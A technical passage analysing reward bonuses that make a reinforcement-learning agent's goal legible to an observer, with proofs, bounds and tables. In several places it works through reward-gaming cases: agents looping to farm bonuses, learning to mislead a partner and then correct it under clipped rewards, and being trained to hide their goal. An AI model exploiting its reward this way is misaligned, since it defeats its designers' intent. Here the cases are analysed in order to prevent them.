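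Faria, Melo and Paiva argue that the current state-action pair is enough to infer the agent's intention, because each decision in an MDP is independent of earlier states and actions. That independence holds only when the goal is known. If the observer knew that the agent was heading for B, earlier steps would not help it predict the next one. Because the observer doesn't know the goal, earlier steps are still evidence about it. If the agent's first three steps were all to the left, a Bayesian observer would give B a probability of 0.98, whereas the single-action posterior would still be 0.8.

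The same paper relates its reward to the legible MDP through the *total variation distance*, which Li writes as ½ Σ |b(g) − truth(g)|. When the truth is one-hot, this equals 1 − b(g*), so minimising it maximises the probability of the true goal. The smoothed belief-first KL is roughly this distance multiplied by ln(1/ε), minus the belief's entropy. Computing the probability afresh from each action removes the dependence on history. Li credits the switch from KL to total variation instead, but that can't be right, because 1 − b(g*) depends on the history whenever b does.

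Ignoring the history makes planning much easier because the reward depends only on the state and the action. Standard MDP methods can then find the best policy without adding the observer's belief to the state. Faria, Melo and Paiva compared their method with the legible MDP in mazes of 40 to 5,625 states, with a two-hour limit per problem. Their method was much faster, and its routes were about as legible by either method's measure. But the two methods failed to finish at very different rates, and the comparison left out the slowest problems to balance the results. It may therefore provide little evidence about the hardest cases, where an agent might have to undo a misleading start.

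People also seem to benefit from the simpler reward. According to Li, participants in an online guessing game identified the agent's goal 85% of the time when it followed this method and 70% when it took the most efficient actions. They also answered faster, in an average of 15.7 seconds instead of 18.2. Participants presumably remembered the agent's earlier moves, so a reward that doesn't depend on history can still produce behaviour that suits an observer who remembers it. Faria and colleagues later extended the approach to teams.

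The simplification is most likely to do harm when the observer already has a strong belief. If the observer is sure of the right exit, the single-action reward is still higher for a clear step than for an equally quick but ambiguous one, even though the clear step gives the observer no useful information. If the observer is sure of the wrong exit, the reward gives the agent no extra incentive to correct that belief. The truth-first divergence accounts for both cases, but computing it requires a running estimate of the observer's belief.

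## Turning the divergence into a reward at each step

The truth-first divergence scores a belief, but a learner needs a reward for each action. A designer can get from one to the other in at least four ways, and these give the agent different incentives even when the observer's beliefs are the same. Write Dₜ for the divergence at step t, which is −ln bₜ(g*). The agent's action at step t changes it to Dₜ₊₁. Leaving out the weight β, the four added rewards are:

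| Form | Added to the reward for the action at step t |
|---|---|
| Running penalty | −Dₜ₊₁ |
| Gain bonus | Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁ |
| Best-so-far bonus | min(D₀, …, Dₜ) − Dₜ₊₁ |
| Potential-based form | Dₜ − γDₜ₊₁ |

### A charge at every step

The running penalty subtracts β times the remaining divergence from the reward at every step. An agent that leaves the observer undecided between four exits loses 1.39β per step until it does something informative, so it has a strong reason to be clear early. The legible MDP works this way, with L2 distance in place of KL. The penalty stops when the episode ends, so the agent also has a reason to finish quickly, even if the observer still expects the wrong exit.

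Liu and colleagues state their aim as a running penalty, though their agents train on a different reward. The printed formula for this aim discounts the task reward but not the divergence. With γ = 0.9, a point of task reward twenty steps into an episode adds only 0.12 to the return, while a nat of divergence at the same step counts in full. Over a long episode, the divergence would therefore matter more and more relative to the task reward.

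### A bonus for each improvement

The agents receive the gain bonus, β(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁). An agent that leaves the observer undecided receives neither a bonus nor a penalty at that step.

The training loop runs as follows.

1. At the start of an episode, the program resets the environment, gives each agent a goal and sets every belief to equal probabilities.
2. At each step, every agent updates its belief about its partners' goals from the actions it has just seen.
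3. The agent then estimates what its partners believe about its own goal.
4. It chooses an action from its observation, its own goal and its belief about its partners' goals. It usually takes the action with the highest estimated return, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random, so that it keeps exploring.
5. The environment carries out all the actions together and returns the next state and the task rewards.
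6. The program works out how far the divergence has fallen since the step before, multiplies this by β, adds it to the task reward for the previous action, and updates the agent's policy.

The bonus arrives one step late because the observer has to see an action before its belief can change. At the first step there is no earlier action, so the bonus is zero. If the episode stops on success, the loop as printed ends before it processes the last reward, which includes the point for succeeding, so a working program needs one more pass through the loop.

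Since the bonus changes only the reward in the training data, the designer can keep an ordinary single-agent learning algorithm. Liu and colleagues argue that each agent's problem reduces to an MDP once its input includes its belief about its partners' goals, but this input leaves out the second-order belief on which the bonus depends.

### The bonus as a log-ratio

Bayes' rule gives the gain bonus a simple form. The update multiplies the belief in the true goal by π(a|s,g*) and divides it by m(a) = Σₕ bₜ(h) π(a|s,h), the probability that the observer gave to the action before seeing it. Taking logarithms,

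Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁ = ln [π(a|s,g*) / m(a)].

The agent earns a bonus when its action is more probable under the true goal than under the observer's overall prediction. In the two-exit example, a step left has probability 0.8 under the true goal. An undecided observer expects it with probability 0.5, so the bonus is ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. After that step, the observer expects another step left with probability 0.68, so the second step earns only ln(0.8/0.68), or 0.16.

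The average bonus can't be negative if the agent chooses its actions with the probabilities that the observer expects of an agent with that goal. The average is then

Σₐ π(a|s,g*) ln [π(a|s,g*) / m(a)],

which is itself a KL divergence, from the likelihoods under the true goal to the observer's mixture. For the first step of the two-exit example it is 0.19 nats. The agent gains 0.47 when it steps left, eight times in ten, and loses 0.92 when it steps right.

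A trained agent doesn't have to act with those probabilities. If it always steps left, it earns 0.47, more than the average. If a wall that the observer doesn't know about makes it step right half the time, it loses 0.22 on average. It has to step left about 66% of the time to break even. An agent can therefore steadily lose reward by following a good route that its observer models badly.

### Mutual information without an observer

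The average over actions links the gain bonus to the earlier method of Strouse and colleagues, who pay an agent for the *mutual information* between its goal and its actions. This measures how much, on average, seeing the action in a given state tells someone about the goal. They add to the reward at each step

β Σₐ π_g(a|s) ln [π_g(a|s) / π₀(a|s)],

where π_g is the agent's own policy for goal g. The *base policy* π₀ averages the agent's policies over all goals, weighted by how often each goal occurs. Strouse and colleagues describe π₀ as the agent's habit when it doesn't know the goal.

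The information term has the same form as the average gain bonus, but it uses the agent's actual policies instead of the observer's likelihood model, and the fixed frequencies of the goals instead of the observer's current belief. The two are equal if the agent's policies match the likelihoods and the observer has seen nothing yet, but they differ once the observer's belief changes. In the two-exit example, the information term is 0.19 at every step, while the average gain bonus falls from 0.19 to 0.04 once the observer gives B a probability of 0.8. The information term therefore keeps rewarding an agent for repeating what its observer already knows.

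Because the information term is computed from the agent's own policies, the agent can also raise it by making its policies for different goals as different as possible, whether or not an outsider could tell what the differences meant. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that a partner with limited computing power may not decode everything the agent reveals. They treat the mutual information as an upper limit on how well the partner can infer the goal, so if it is zero, the partner can't do better than chance.

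The gain bonus scores only the action the agent took, whereas Strouse and colleagues average over all the actions it might have taken, which removes some of the noise. They also adjust the policy directly to raise this average in the current state. They mention an earlier algorithm by Teh and colleagues that used the log-ratio for the sampled action alone, but with the opposite sign, because it was meant to keep the policies for different goals similar. Strouse and colleagues also offer a second version for partners who see where the agent is but not what it does. This version uses the mutual information between goals and states, and it requires counting how often the agent visits each state under each goal.

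The experiment used a 5 × 5 grid with a goal in each top corner. The agent trained alone, with the information term's weight, β, set to 0.025 to share its goal, −0.025 to hide it, or zero. Its policy was then frozen while an observer learned to infer the goal from the agent's movements and reach it too. The sharing agent revealed its goal with its first step, going left for the left-hand goal and right for the right-hand one. The hiding agent went straight up for as long as it could without lengthening its route. Observers took about 30% longer to reach the goal with a hiding agent than with a sharing one. With β at zero, their time fell between the two but closer to the sharing result, and it varied more from run to run.

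These figures use the best of ten observers for each agent, so they describe a partner that has learned well. They also don't show that the term can make an agent give up reward to be clear, because the agent in the grid only had to choose between routes of the same length. In a second game, the agent did give up reward, but to hide its goal. Each player needed a key to open a door, and the agent could take either a key for one particular door or a more distant master key that opened both. With β = −0.25, it learned to fetch the master key in about half of the runs. With β = 0.25, it took the shortest route, as it did with no information term.

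### Comparing the new belief with the best so far

Like Liu and colleagues, Tian and colleagues model the partner, but they compare the partner's new belief with its best belief so far in the episode. While the belief only improves, the best belief so far is also the most recent, so the result equals the gain bonus. The two bonuses differ when the observer becomes less sure. The next table shows an observer whose belief in the true goal rises, falls, stays the same and then recovers.

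| Belief before → after | Gain bonus | Best-so-far bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 → 0.80 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.80 → 0.50 | −0.47 | −0.47 |
| 0.50 → 0.50 | 0 | −0.47 |
| 0.50 → 0.80 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Total | 1.16 | 0.22 |

With the gain bonus, the agent loses reward once when it confuses the observer and gets the same amount back when it corrects the confusion. With Tian and colleagues' version, it loses reward at every step until the observer has recovered, and it earns nothing for the recovery itself. In effect, the agent receives a gain bonus each time the observer's belief improves on its previous best, and a penalty at each step for any shortfall from that best.

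This penalizes temporary confusion. In a game such as bridge, where an early bid can make a partner optimistic and a later one can reverse that, the agent has a stronger reason to avoid misleading bids than it would under the gain bonus. But the penalty for a given belief depends on how well the agent was doing before. An agent that has raised the observer's belief in the true goal to 0.95 and then lets it fall to 0.5 loses 0.64 per step, while an agent that never got beyond 0.5 loses nothing. To predict its reward exactly, a learner would therefore need the best belief so far as an additional input.

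### What the discount does to the gain bonus

If γ = 1, each intermediate divergence appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the gain bonuses add up to the first divergence minus the last. With a smaller discount, the two appearances have slightly different weights and don't quite cancel. Grouping the terms by divergence gives

Σₜ₌₀ γᵗ(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁) = D₀ + Σₜ₌₁ (γᵗ − γᵗ⁻¹)Dₜ = D₀ − (1 − γ) Σₜ₌₁ γᵗ⁻¹Dₜ,

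where the sums continue indefinitely. D₀ depends only on the observer's initial belief, so the agent can't change it. The remaining term is a running penalty of weight 1 − γ. A gain bonus of weight β therefore ranks policies in exactly the same order as a running penalty of weight β(1 − γ), and has the same optimal policies.

So the gain bonus pursues a discounted version of Liu and colleagues' stated aim, but more weakly than β suggests. The equivalent penalty has a weight of β/10 when γ = 0.9 and β/100 when γ = 0.99. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 to make the agent plan further ahead also makes early clarity a tenth as valuable at each step, even though each bonus stays the same.

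The weights (1 − γ)γᵗ⁻¹ add up to 1, so the discounted total is the initial divergence minus a weighted average of the later ones. This total resembles Dragan and Srinivasa's score for a whole motion, except that the gain bonus averages the logarithm of the probability instead of the probability itself.

If an episode ends after T steps, the equivalent running penalty is β(1 − γ)Dₜ for each belief before the last and the full βD_T for the last. The last divergence therefore has weight γᵀ⁻¹ after discounting, as if the observer held that belief forever. An ordinary running penalty has no such final term, so an agent can avoid further penalties by finishing early, but the gain bonus still penalizes it for leaving the observer misinformed.

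Two four-step episodes with four possible goals show how much timing matters. In one, the observer's belief in the true goal rises late (0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0.8, 0.95). In the other, it rises early (0.25, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95, 0.95). The table gives the total added reward for each episode with β = 1.

| Form | Late, γ = 1 | Early, γ = 1 | Late, γ = 0.9 | Early, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running penalty | −2.35 | −0.43 | −2.23 | −0.40 |
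| Gain bonus | 1.335 | 1.335 | 1.13 | 1.31 |
| Best-so-far bonus | 1.335 | 1.335 | 1.13 | 1.31 |
| Potential-based form, final potential zero | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

With γ = 1, the gain bonus is the same for both episodes, because only the final belief counts and both end at 0.95. The early episode earns a gain bonus 0.18 higher with γ = 0.9, but only 0.02 higher with γ = 0.99. Under the running penalty with γ = 0.9, the difference between the episodes is 1.83, ten times the difference in gain bonus, as the identity implies.

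In Liu and colleagues' maze, each wasted move loses the agent 0.1 points. With γ = 0.9 and the truth-first divergence, β would have to be about 0.55 for the difference between these two episodes to offset one wasted move at the start. With γ = 0.99, it would have to be more than 5. At the weights of 0.01 and 0.1 that Liu and colleagues compared, the gain bonus alone would therefore rarely outweigh the penalty for a detour, unless their program used the larger, belief-first divergence. The bonus may still help an agent find clear routes while it is learning, and the task reward may already favour those routes because they help the follower.

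### The potential-based form

The theorem of Ng and colleagues guarantees that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward changes no optimal policy, whatever function Φ of the state the designer chooses. Setting Φ = −D turns the divergence into a potential, which is highest when the observer is certain of the true goal. The added reward is then Dₜ − γDₜ₊₁. It differs from the gain bonus only by the factor γ, and the gain bonus splits into two parts:

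Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁ = (Dₜ − γDₜ₊₁) − (1 − γ)Dₜ₊₁.

The first part is potential-based, so it can't change which policy is best. Any change comes from the second part, the running penalty from the identity above.

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that when episodes end, the final potential must not depend on what the agent did, and that it is usually set to zero to ensure this. In the late episode, the last step then earns the whole remaining 0.22 nats, whatever the observer ends up believing. Every complete episode earns D₀ in total, which is why the potential-based row has the same figure throughout. If the designer leaves the final potential at −D, the agent has an incentive to improve the observer's last belief, and the best policy may change. The gain bonus can change the best policy for the same reason, even when γ = 1, because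 it matches the potential-based form at every earlier step but also counts the final belief.

If a potential-based reward can't change the best policy, it can only affect how the agent learns. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) showed that, in Q-learning with a table of values, a learner with the added reward behaves exactly like one without it whose initial estimates are set to Φ. This holds if both have the same experiences and choose actions by comparing the estimates within a state. With Φ = −D, the agent's initial estimates are lower for situations where the observer is misinformed than for those where the observer knows the goal. Once the agent has tried an ambiguous step and a clear one, it rates the clear one higher and is more likely to try it again. As it gathers experience, the task reward corrects these estimates.

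The potential-based form therefore suits tasks whose own reward already favours the clear route, because it won't make the agent overdo clarity. Other tasks need the gain bonus or a running penalty.

### Why the belief has to be part of the state

The theorem requires Φ to be a function of the state. If the state contains only the players' positions, −D doesn't qualify, because the same positions can occur with different beliefs. For potentials of this kind, Bahrpeyma's survey concludes that the guarantee applies to an enlarged state made up of the original state and the belief. This works well for a Bayesian observer who sees every action, because its next belief depends only on its current belief and the agent's state and action. An LSTM observer is harder to include because the state would have to contain the network's whole internal summary of the history. Two histories can produce the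 same belief but different summaries, and so lead to different beliefs after the next action.

A Q-learner can overrate clear approaches if its state leaves out the observer's belief. Suppose two approaches to the same square take equally long and earn the same task reward, but the divergence on arrival is 0.2 after the clear approach and 1.4 after the ambiguous one. With γ = 0.9, the agent loses 0.18β on arrival in the first case and 1.26β in the second. It should recover the difference in later steps, making the two approaches equally good over the whole episode. But a learner whose state contains only position stores a single set of values for the square, averaged over both cases, so its estimates can't reflect the larger recovery after the ambiguous approach. As a result, it overrates the clear approach by 1.08β relative to the ambiguous one.

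A learner that judges each action by the sum of the rewards that actually followed it doesn't make this mistake, because the added rewards from step t onwards total Dₜ, which the current action can't affect. Liu and colleagues' leader uses Q-learning, with positions and the true exit as its inputs. Replacing its gain bonus with the potential-based form would secure the guarantee only if the leader also received the observer's belief as an input.

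Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, show how to do this in a different setting. Their agent has to complete tasks in stages, such as fetching coffee and then taking it to an office, but its unreliable sensors mean it can't be sure which stage it has reached. It keeps a belief over the stages and receives a potential-based reward for moving that belief towards completion. The potential is an average over the stages, weighted by the belief, and the policy network receives the belief along with the state. Their agent's belief is about its own progress, whereas here the belief is a partner's, about the agent's goal. The construction still carries over directly because the theorem holds for any function of the enlarged state, including −D.

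### When the partner is learning too

Devlin and Kudenko (2011) extended the original theorem from a single learner to several in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*. With several learners, the natural equivalent of an optimal policy is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies in which no agent can increase its own return by changing only its own policy. Devlin and Kudenko proved that potential-based rewards leave the Nash equilibria unchanged, no matter how many of the agents receive them. They also showed that Wiewiora's equivalence with initial estimates still holds.

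The learners may still end up in a different equilibrium because the added reward changes what they explore, and this could help a leader and a follower. The leader gains nothing from a detour that makes its goal clear if the follower ignores its early steps, and the follower loses nothing by ignoring those steps if the leader never makes such a detour. The pair can therefore get stuck in an equilibrium that takes eighteen moves when another takes sixteen. A potential-based reward can make the leader try clear routes early in training, which gives the follower something to learn from, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will reach the better equilibrium.

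Rewards of other forms lack this protection, and who receives them can matter as well as how large they are. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, studied a cooking game in which one player passes ingredients across a counter to another. A bonus for putting an ingredient in the pot prevented cooperation when only the player at the pot received it, but enabled cooperation when both players shared it. Liu and colleagues give the gain bonus to the agent whose goal the observer is inferring. This seems reasonable, since that agent's actions change the observer's belief, but the follower gets no bonus for paying attention and has to learn its part from the task reward.

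A partner that is learning may also change how it interprets actions, which changes the potential. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, noted that the earlier proofs assume a state's potential stays the same, and they extended the guarantee to potentials that vary over time. For the guarantee to hold, the program must use the old state's potential as it was when the agent left and the new state's potential as it is when the agent arrives. Tian and colleagues' belief network and the follower's recogniser in Liu and colleagues' maze both stay fixed during an episode, so a potential based on either would also stay fixed during an episode.

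This is harder when the learning program keeps old transitions in a buffer and trains on them repeatedly, as many do, because the observer's recogniser may have changed by the time the program reuses a transition. Bahrpeyma notes that recomputing both potentials with the current recogniser gives a valid potential-based reward for that recogniser, but the agent then learns from a series of slightly different rewards. If the program updates only the potential on arrival and keeps the old one for departure, the terms no longer cancel along the episode and the guarantee no longer holds.

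## When the bonus stays bounded

An agent's bonus can become too large in three ways. A single step can earn or lose an infinite amount, which ruins the learner's estimates. The bonuses in one episode can add up to more than the reward for the task. The agent may also find a loop that earns a bonus on every lap, so it never finishes the task. These problems need separate checks, because a bonus can be finite at every step and still reward endless laps.

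### The most an agent can earn

Grouping the gain bonuses by divergence, as before, gives the discounted total for an episode of T steps:

D₀ − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ⁻¹Dₜ − γᵀ⁻¹D_T,

where the sum runs from t = 1 to T − 1. Each divergence is minus the logarithm of a probability, so it can't be negative. The formula therefore starts with D₀ and only subtracts from it, and the total never exceeds D₀. For four equally likely goals this cap is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. With γ below 1, the agent reaches the cap only if its first action makes the observer certain of the true goal and the observer stays certain.

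The proof holds in every episode, however the agent behaves, as long as D₀ is finite and the program adds and subtracts the same number for each intermediate belief. It doesn't use Bayes' rule or require the observer's model of the agent to be right.

The cap depends on the observer's initial belief. If the observer initially gives the true goal a probability of 0.01, the agent can earn up to 4.6 nats for correcting that belief. Such cases are rare if the observer's initial beliefs match how often each goal comes up. With four goals that occur 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% of the time, the cap is 4.6 nats for each rare goal and 0.03 for the common one, and the average is 0.17. When beliefs and frequencies match, the average cap equals the entropy of the initial belief, which is at most ln n for n goals.

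### The most an agent can lose

The log-ratio form of the gain bonus is ln[π(a|s,g*)/m(a)]. The observer's prediction m(a) is at most 1, so an action with likelihood ρ under the true goal loses the agent at most ln(1/ρ). In the open grid with four exits and λ = 1, the least likely action is a step directly away from a diagonal goal. Its likelihood is about 0.06, so no step loses more than about 2.8 nats.

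The possible loss grows with λ. If the best and worst of an agent's k actions in a state differ in value by Δ, a softmax likelihood is at least e^(−λΔ)/k, so the loss is at most λΔ + ln k. In the same grid with λ = 10, this is about 21 nats. With β = 0.1, one bad step could lose the agent 2.1 points, twice what it earns for success in the maze of Liu and colleagues.

If the observer gives the action zero likelihood under the true goal, the loss is infinite, and the observer's belief in that goal drops to zero and stays there. The next bonus is infinity minus infinity, which a program stores as "not a number", and the error spreads to every estimate that uses that bonus. If the action has zero likelihood under all the goals, the update divides zero by zero and the whole belief is undefined.

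This is likely to happen during training if the observer rules out inefficient moves. Suppose the observer assigns zero likelihood to three of an agent's five actions because they are wasteful, and the agent explores by picking an action at random one time in ten. It then takes one of the three with probability 0.06 at each step. Over fifty steps, it has a 95% chance of doing so at least once.

A designer can prevent this by giving every action a minimum likelihood. Mixing the softmax with a 5% chance of a random action gives each of five actions a likelihood of at least 0.01, which limits the loss at any step to 4.6 nats. The mixture also describes an exploring agent better. But small losses can still add up. With γ = 0.9, an agent that lost 4.6 nats at every step would lose 46 in all, and without a discount the total would have no limit.

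A floor on the belief limits how negative the total can get. If the program treats any b(g*) below 0.001 as 0.001, no divergence exceeds 6.9 nats. The later divergences enter the total as a weighted average, so with four equally likely goals the total can't fall below 1.39 − 6.9 = −5.5 nats, however long the episode lasts. With the floor of 10⁻¹⁰ mentioned earlier, the limit is −21.6 nats.

The designer may want both floors. A belief floor applied only in scoring keeps the penalty finite when the observer's belief in the true goal is zero, but the observer still can't recover. The likelihood floor makes recovery possible. While the observer's belief in the true goal is below the belief floor, though, the agent is neither penalized for misleading the observer further nor rewarded for starting to correct that belief.

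### Proposition 1

Liu and colleagues ask whether an agent that receives the bonus will still finish its task. They call a policy *complete* if, from every initial state, there is a finite number of steps within which the agent reaches its goal with probability 1. This strict definition excludes an agent that pauses at random one step in ten, because it will almost surely arrive eventually but there is no step by which it is certain to have arrived.

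They worry that an agent will loop to collect bonuses instead of reaching its goal. In their example, an agent must pass through two intermediate states to reach a goal worth 100 points, and the designer adds 2 points for each of the first two moves as guidance. The agent can then circle through the first three states indefinitely. If the move back to the start earns nothing, each lap earns 4 points before discounting. With γ = 0.9, endless laps are worth 14 points and going straight to the goal is worth 85, so the agent still finishes. With γ = 0.99, the laps are worth 134 and the direct route 102, so the agent does better by looping.

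Proposition 1 is meant to prevent the agent from earning bonus by going around a loop. It requires the observer to hold the same belief about the agent's goal every time the agent is in a given state. According to the proof, the discounted gain bonuses around a loop add up to at most the divergence at the start minus the divergence at the end. If the two beliefs are the same, this difference is zero, so a lap can never earn a positive total bonus.

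This inequality is correct for γ = 1 but can fail for any smaller discount. Take a loop of two steps in which the observer starts undecided between four exits, becomes certain of the right one, and is then undecided again. The divergences are 1.386, 0 and 1.386. With γ = 0.9, the bonus for the lap is

(1.386 − 0) + 0.9 × (0 − 1.386) = +0.139,

when the proof says it should be at most zero. The agent receives its gain immediately and pays for it one step later, at a discount.

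The correct limit for a loop of L steps that returns to the starting belief is (1 − γᴸ⁻¹)D₀, which is 0.139 for two steps and 0.85 for ten. The printed inequality holds when no step in the loop incurs a loss, but then a loop that returns to the starting belief can't have any gains either.

Even so, the agent can collect only a limited bonus by looping. Each lap of the two-step loop starts two steps later than the one before, so its discounted value is 0.81 times the previous lap's, and endless laps add up to 0.139/(1 − 0.81) = 0.73 nats. For the ten-step loop, the total is 1.30 nats. Both totals are below D₀, consistent with the cap.

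A positive bonus for one lap therefore doesn't show that an agent benefits from looping. Bahrpeyma makes a similar point about potential-based shaping, where steps around a cycle may carry positive rewards and what matters is that no policy can raise its total by looping. With the potential-based form, one lap of the two-step loop earns 0.26 nats, more than with the gain bonus. But an agent that stands still for two steps in front of an undecided observer earns the same 0.26, so the lap gives it no advantage. With the gain bonus, endless laps earn more than standing still, which earns nothing, but less than making the observer certain and leaving it certain, which earns 1.39.

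The proposition's condition is also described as necessary, but the cap holds without it. The proof assumes the condition and derives a result from it, which could at best show that the condition is sufficient.

Li cites the journal version by Liu and colleagues and credits the method with a formal proof of completeness, so the claim seems to appear in that version too. Because Li doesn't discuss the inequality, the citation isn't evidence that anyone corrected it.

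### Why the observer's belief changes around a loop

A Bayesian observer will usually violate the condition in Proposition 1, because its belief depends on the agent's whole path. This example returns to the open grid with λ = 1, where A is due north, B due west, C to the north-west and D due east, but the true exit is now A. The agent steps up and then down, returning to where it began. The table gives the likelihood of each step.

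| Exit | Step up | Step down | Product | Belief after both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.711 | 0.096 | 0.068 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.096 | 0.440 | 0.042 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.440 | 0.060 | 0.026 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.096 | 0.440 | 0.042 | 0.24 |

The belief in A has risen from 0.25 to 0.38, although the agent has made no progress. The step up fits A well and the step down fits it badly, but the two don't cancel, because a move has a likelihood of 0.711 when it is the only efficient one and 0.440 when it is one of two. Once the agent has stepped up, B and D are diagonal to it, so stepping down is one of two efficient moves toward either.

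Each further lap raises the belief in A, to 0.52 after two laps, 0.65 after three and 0.98 after ten. So the bonus rewards the agent for pacing back and forth, even with γ = 1. The first three laps earn 0.42, 0.31 and 0.22 nats, and later bonuses keep shrinking because the observer has less left to learn. Without a discount, endless pacing earns 1.39 nats in total, exactly the cap. Walking towards A would raise the belief much faster, to 0.71 after two steps.

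In the maze, a state repeats only when both the agent and the follower return to their earlier positions. This makes repeats less common but doesn't remove the dependence on history. The condition would hold for an observer that judged only from the current positions, such as one that guessed the exit nearest to the agent. It would also hold if the designer made the observer's belief part of the state, because states with different beliefs would then count as different. A loop that returned to the same belief could still earn a small positive bonus, as the two-step example shows.

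The cap applies to what the agent actually receives, but a Q-learner whose input leaves out the observer's belief can estimate a value above it. Suppose nearly all its experience of these two steps comes from first laps, so it estimates a bonus of 0.75 nats for the step up and −0.33 for the step down. With γ = 0.9, its estimate for endless pacing would be 2.4 nats, well above the cap of 1.39. If it then tried pacing, the bonuses would shrink and its estimates would fall, but it could waste a lot of training this way.

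A penalty for each move gives some protection against this. At 0.1 points per move, the mistaken estimate makes pacing look better than standing still only if β is above about 0.42, more than four times the larger of the two weights that Liu and colleagues compared.

### Whether the agent still finishes

The cap gives a more useful condition for finishing than Proposition 1 does. A policy's total bonus is β(D₀ − W), where W is the weighted average of the later divergences. W is never negative, so a policy that never finishes can't earn a bonus of more than βD₀. A policy that finishes earns a bonus of βD₀ minus β times its own W. The bonus can therefore make not finishing more attractive only if the task reward for finishing is worth less than β times the finishing policy's W.

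Suppose finishing is worth 0.4 points more than not finishing, and β = 0.1. The bonus can reverse the choice only if W is above 4 nats, meaning the observer typically gives the true goal a probability below 0.02 along the route. Such a route would be unusually misleading. With β = 0.01, W would have to be above 40 nats.

This condition also covers a failure that doesn't involve loops. Suppose the only way to exit B first leads a long way towards C, so the observer gives B a probability of about 0.05 for most of the journey. The divergence then averages about 3 nats, while an agent that stands still leaves it at 1.39. With β = 0.1, the agent loses 0.16 points in bonuses by setting off. If finishing earns only 0.1 points more than standing still before bonuses, the agent does better by not moving. A smaller β or a larger reward for success would prevent this, but a limit on loops would not.

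### Ways to break the cap

The cap depends on the agent losing as much when the observer becomes confused as it earns when the observer recovers. If a designer rewarded the gains but ignored the losses, perhaps to avoid discouraging exploration, the agent in the two-step loop would earn 1.386 nats on every second step and lose nothing in between. Repeating the loop forever would be worth 1.386/0.19 = 7.3 nats with γ = 0.9, more than five times the cap, and 70 nats with γ = 0.99. The same mistake led an agent learning to ride a bicycle to ride in circles, because it was rewarded for moving toward its goal but not penalized for moving away.

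A less extreme loop can also exceed the cap. In the two-exit example, an agent that alternates between stepping left and right moves the observer's belief back and forth between 0.5 and 0.8. If the agent receives only the gains, it earns 0.47 nats every second step, or 2.5 in total with γ = 0.9, compared with a cap of 0.69.

The cap still holds if each loss counts for at least γ times its full size, because every bonus is then no larger than the potential-based reward Dₜ − γDₜ₊₁, and the discounted total of those rewards can't exceed D₀. With γ = 0.9, a designer could ignore up to a tenth of each loss. Ignoring any more would make the two-step loop worth more than D₀.

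Clipping the bonus can do similar damage, even when the limits are symmetric. Deep reinforcement learning programs often clip rewards to keep training stable. Suppose a program clips each bonus to the range −0.5 to 0.5. One very misleading step raises the divergence by 1.5 nats, and three clear steps then lower it by 0.5 each. The agent loses only 0.5 for the misleading step but gains the full 1.5 for the recovery. Repeating this cycle forever gives a discounted total of 2.1 nats with γ = 0.9 and 25 with γ = 0.99, so the agent learns to mislead its partner in one step and correct the impression over several. Clipping the divergence itself is safe, because the same clipped number is subtracted at one step and added back at the next.

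Resetting the observer's belief also creates an unpenalized loss. In the training loop of Liu and colleagues, the agent isn't penalized when the observer's belief resets at the start of a new episode. This is harmless because the learner adds up rewards separately for each episode. But if the agent can trigger a reset within an episode, it can collect the bonus repeatedly. Suppose the program resets the belief whenever the observer loses sight of the agent. The agent can reveal its goal, go behind a wall, come out and reveal it again. If each cycle takes two steps, the agent earns the same 7.3 nats as one that is never penalized for losses.

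If the program penalizes the agent for the reset, the cap of 1.39 nats applies again. But in some tasks, such as collecting a sequence of food items, the goal changes partway through and the observer has something new to learn. The designer may then want to reward the agent anew for each goal. In that case, the cap applies to each goal separately, and the total depends on the number of goals.

An observer that learns during the episode can also break the cap. Suppose the observer's network gives a divergence of 0.2 nats when the agent arrives in a situation, and an update then raises this to 0.5 for the same history. If the program uses 0.2 for the arrival and 0.5 for the next departure, the agent can gain 0.3 nats of bonus without having been penalised for the increase. Every such update raises the limit on the undiscounted total by the size of the increase. If the program instead keeps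 the stored 0.2 for the departure, the cap holds, but the agent loses 0.3 nats of bonus for a change it didn't cause. Liu and colleagues and Tian and colleagues avoid this choice because their recognisers don't change during an episode.

### How the other rewards behave in a loop

The next table compares five added rewards in an endless episode with four equally likely goals, γ = 0.9 and a weight of 1. In the first column of figures, the agent's first step makes the observer certain of the goal, and the observer stays certain. In the second, the observer alternates between certain and undecided. In the third, the observer never learns anything about the goal.

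| Added reward | Stays certain | Alternates | Stays undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain bonus | 1.39 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Gains only, losses ignored | 1.39 | 7.30 | 0 |
| Best-so-far bonus | 1.39 | −5.18 | 0 |
| Potential-based form | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Running penalty | 0 | −6.57 | −13.86 |

The agent does best by alternating only when the program ignores losses.

The best-so-far bonus of Tian and colleagues has the same upper limit as the gain bonus, because its rewards for new bests can't total more than D₀. Its penalties have no such limit, because they recur until the observer recovers. If the observer becomes certain and is then undecided for the rest of the episode, the total bonus with γ = 0.9 is −11.1 nats, compared with +0.14 nats under the gain bonus.

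This can give the agent a reason to withhold information that its partner could use. Suppose its route includes ten unavoidable steps during which the observer's belief in the true goal will be 0.5, whatever it was before. Without a discount, an agent that first raises the belief from 0.25 to 0.95 ends those steps with about −5.1 nats, while an agent that never raises it above 0.5 ends with 0.69. Penalties have less time to build up in a short game, so the problem is smaller in bridge bidding than it would be in a long maze.

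The single-action posterior used in PoL-MDP has a different weakness, because it keeps rewarding the agent for repeating what the observer already knows. The bonus is at most 1 per step, so the discounted total can reach 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 with γ = 0.9 and 100 with γ = 0.99, and an agent can collect much of it by lingering.

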